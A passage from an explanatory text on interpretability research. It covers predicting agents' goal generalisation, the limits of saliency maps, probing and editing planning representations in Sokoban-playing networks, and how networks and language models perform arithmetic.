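$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where S is a table, the same for all agents, of how strongly each feature affects learning and how features affect one another. Training on a goal g changes w until the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant:

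$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi_g$$

The probability that the agent chooses an object is proportional to eᵛ, and reaching neither object counts as a value of zero.

With the published values of S and τ, an agent trained only on a red cross should value a blue cross at about 0.57 and a red ring at about −1.34. In a maze with both, it should reach the blue cross first in about 58 per cent of episodes, the red ring in 9 per cent, and neither in 33 per cent. Including the red ring in the test would show that the agent was mainly following the shape, whereas a tester who held out only the blue cross might conclude that it had learned to seek its goal in any colour.

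The method predicts behaviour fairly well. Brown and Young measure error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities match. On training histories left out of the fitting, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices gave an error of 0.092, so the method achieved more than three quarters of the improvement that direct fitting did. When they fitted the method only to agents with one goal, its error on agents with two was 0.185.

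On the data used for fitting, the method correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, or 79.0 per cent excluding episodes that reached neither object. A version without the first goal did much worse, but a version without the order of the two goals did almost as well, with an error of 0.155 on held-out histories. The results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one training run per history.

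### Why saliency maps are only a starting point

Behavioural tests can only distinguish between hypotheses that the tester has thought of. Looking inside the network may suggest others. Saliency maps, which are highlighted images, are one way to do this, but they failed to reveal the Pong shortcut, and people can interpret the same map in conflicting ways.

In CoinRun, the maps that Langosco and colleagues made for the critic highlighted the end wall strongly and sometimes the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws. This could be read as evidence that the critic valued either the coin or the wall. The maps were also unreliable about direction, since a deadly buzzsaw sometimes appeared to raise the expected reward. A direct comparison over 950 images from different parts of the levels was clearer, because showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate.

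Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoided saliency maps because their interpretation can be subjective. They cite Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), who argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, but researchers must then test those hypotheses by changing the game.

### Reading a plan from a network

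Bush and colleagues used probing to study an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Nobody gave this agent a planning procedure or a model of the game. Each layer of its network holds 32 numbers for each square of the board. Probes used these numbers to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. They did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

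The arrows also changed as they might if the agent were planning. In some levels, they first traced a blocked route and then switched to a longer, open one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows became more accurate as the network kept computing.

But a quantity that a probe can decode may play no part in the agent's decisions. Suppose the heap-game memoriser receives the heap size in binary. The last two digits give the remainder on division by 4. For example, 23 is 10111, which ends in 11, or three. A probe could therefore decode the right move from the network's input, even though the memoriser looks up its moves in a table. Comparing the probe with one that sees only the board, as Bush and colleagues did, helps to detect such cases. Still, a network might compute a quantity as a by-product and never use it.

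Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another Sokoban agent trained by reinforcement learning. They scored each probe's predictions, then edited the network's activity to change the probe's prediction and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best of several alternatives (%) |
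|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probes predicted the agent's next direction and next box fairly well, but editing the representations they used rarely changed anything. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses the information it decodes.

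A failed edit is also weak evidence, because the edit may have been the wrong one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later edited individual channels of the same network instead of the combinations the probes had found. The success rate for the agent's own movement rose from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent. They explain that those channels affect behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included many moments when it was pushing one.

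### Editing the plan

Successful edits are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. To change the plan at a square, they added the probe's own weights for the desired answer, wₖ, to the network's activity g:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They marked squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use and pointed the first arrow towards the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

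| Edit | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The control matters because even random vectors often diverted the agent. Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's route worked much better than the 2024 study's edits to its direction, but the tests were quite different. The route edits changed several squares in simple levels made for the purpose, whereas the direction edits changed single steps in hard levels.

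The 2025 study also traced how the network builds its plan. Of the 96 channels in its three layers, 59 store parts of routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 route channels chosen at random still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

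The plan grows in a few repeated operations:

1. The network places short pieces of route next to the boxes and targets.
2. The same small pattern of weights, applied at every square, extends each route by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where routes conflict, the strongest one suppresses the others.

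The researchers found the same main parts in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

The studies differ on whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues describe it as a search from both ends at once. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of several plans before choosing one, but reports this conclusion with low confidence. All three studies conclude that the network represents a plan and acts on it.

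Knowing the mechanism also revealed a shortcut that would be hard to see in play. Every step slightly reduces the reward, so the agent ought to prefer short routes. In one experiment, the 2025 study planted two partly built routes in the network, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares still to fill. The agent took the longer one. Apparently the network selects whichever route connects first and most strongly, which in normal play is usually the shortest.

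### Sokoban on larger boards

Extending a route by one square works the same way on a board of any size, so this agent should cope with boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones it trained on. But the last part of its network accepts only the trained size. The 2024 study therefore replaced that part with a small probe that reads the next action from the rest of the network. The probe agreed with the original part 77.9 per cent of the time. With the probe, the agent solved some boards that had two to three times the area of the trained ones.

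The agent failed on other levels, including every board larger than 15 by 15 in a zig-zag corridor design that can be made any size. It solved another level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. From these scores alone, a tester might conclude that the agent had learned a method that worked only near its training range.

The researchers saw the plan fade as it grew longer, usually after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had made the weights strong enough only for short routes. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the agent solved zig-zags up to 25 by 25. The same method let it solve the other level at up to 40 by 40.

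This is good evidence that the agent already had a procedure for larger boards, because a single multiplier contains no information about how to solve a level. Even with the repair, though, the plan fades on much larger boards, and it can get stuck in a loop if the multiplier is too large.

### How networks do arithmetic

Two findings about arithmetic show how differently networks can reach correct answers. Neither comes from reinforcement learning.

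The first concerns addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained on part of such an addition table sometimes memorise it first and only much later begin to get the remaining sums right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network computes. It represents each number by positions on several circles, then combines the positions of a and b so that each possible answer c gets a score like

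$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where p is the number at which counting starts again and k takes a few values. The score is highest when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1 and k = 5, for example, the right answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1.

This is a learned rule, because the same calculation gives the right answer for pairs that were missing from training. But it works only for one value of p, much as the multiple-of-4 rule works only for one move limit. The network also learned each number's positions separately, so it would have no positions for a number it had never received.

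Language models seem to work differently when they answer without writing out any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four pretrained models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

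The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to simple patterns, and call the combination a "bag of heuristics". One neuron was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded to the size of one of the numbers, to particular digits or to remainders. A later paper, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), cites evidence that removing a model's arithmetic neurons severely damages its arithmetic but leaves many other abilities largely unaffected.

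Several rough patterns can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results that end in 8, and a third for results that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. A model built this way can answer sums it has never seen, so it isn't just recalling them. But the neuron that covers 150 to 180 doesn't help with 1,158, and the model would need other neurons for each new interval.

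This could explain why models so often fail just beyond the longest numbers they trained on, as in the addition experiments by Barman and colleagues, although those used different models. Such a model might still manage long sums by writing them out column by column. Each step then involves only small numbers, and the general rule lies in the order of the written steps. Reinforcement learning could teach that order without changing the neurons that handle each column.

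### When behaviour and internals disagree

A cue intervention can rule out a particular shortcut, and it measures what the agent does. Internal evidence can explain why the agent succeeded and where it is likely to fail. Neither can show that the agent will be right on every input, because researchers can only check cue interventions, probes and edits on a finite number of cases. An analysis of the weights can support a broader conclusion, since the same weights apply to every input, but only if it covers everything that affects the outcome.

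On the larger Sokoban boards, the agent failed although its network contained a suitable procedure. Supporting such a claim requires a repair that adds no knowledge of the task, as the multiplier did. Retraining the network on large boards would not have shown this, because the network could have learned the procedure during retraining. Zero-shot tests allow no practice for the same reason.

The opposite disagreement arises when an agent passes every test but its network appears to contain only a collection of narrow patterns. The tester can then use the internal evidence to choose the next test. For example, if a model relies on neurons that respond to particular intervals, the tester can try sums in a range that few neurons cover. If the model still succeeds, the internal account is incomplete. Nikankin and colleagues identified the important parts of the models using only sums that the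 models had answered correctly, so their description is more reliable for successes than for failures.

As with overfitting, how much such a disagreement matters depends on what the system will be used for. Someone who needs answers only below 1,000 may have no reason to care whether those answers come from one algorithm or from thousands of overlapping patterns.

Even the Sokoban account is incomplete. The 2025 study could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by a single square sometimes changed the plan for no apparent reason. The agent can therefore have a general way of extending routes and still choose badly on a particular board.
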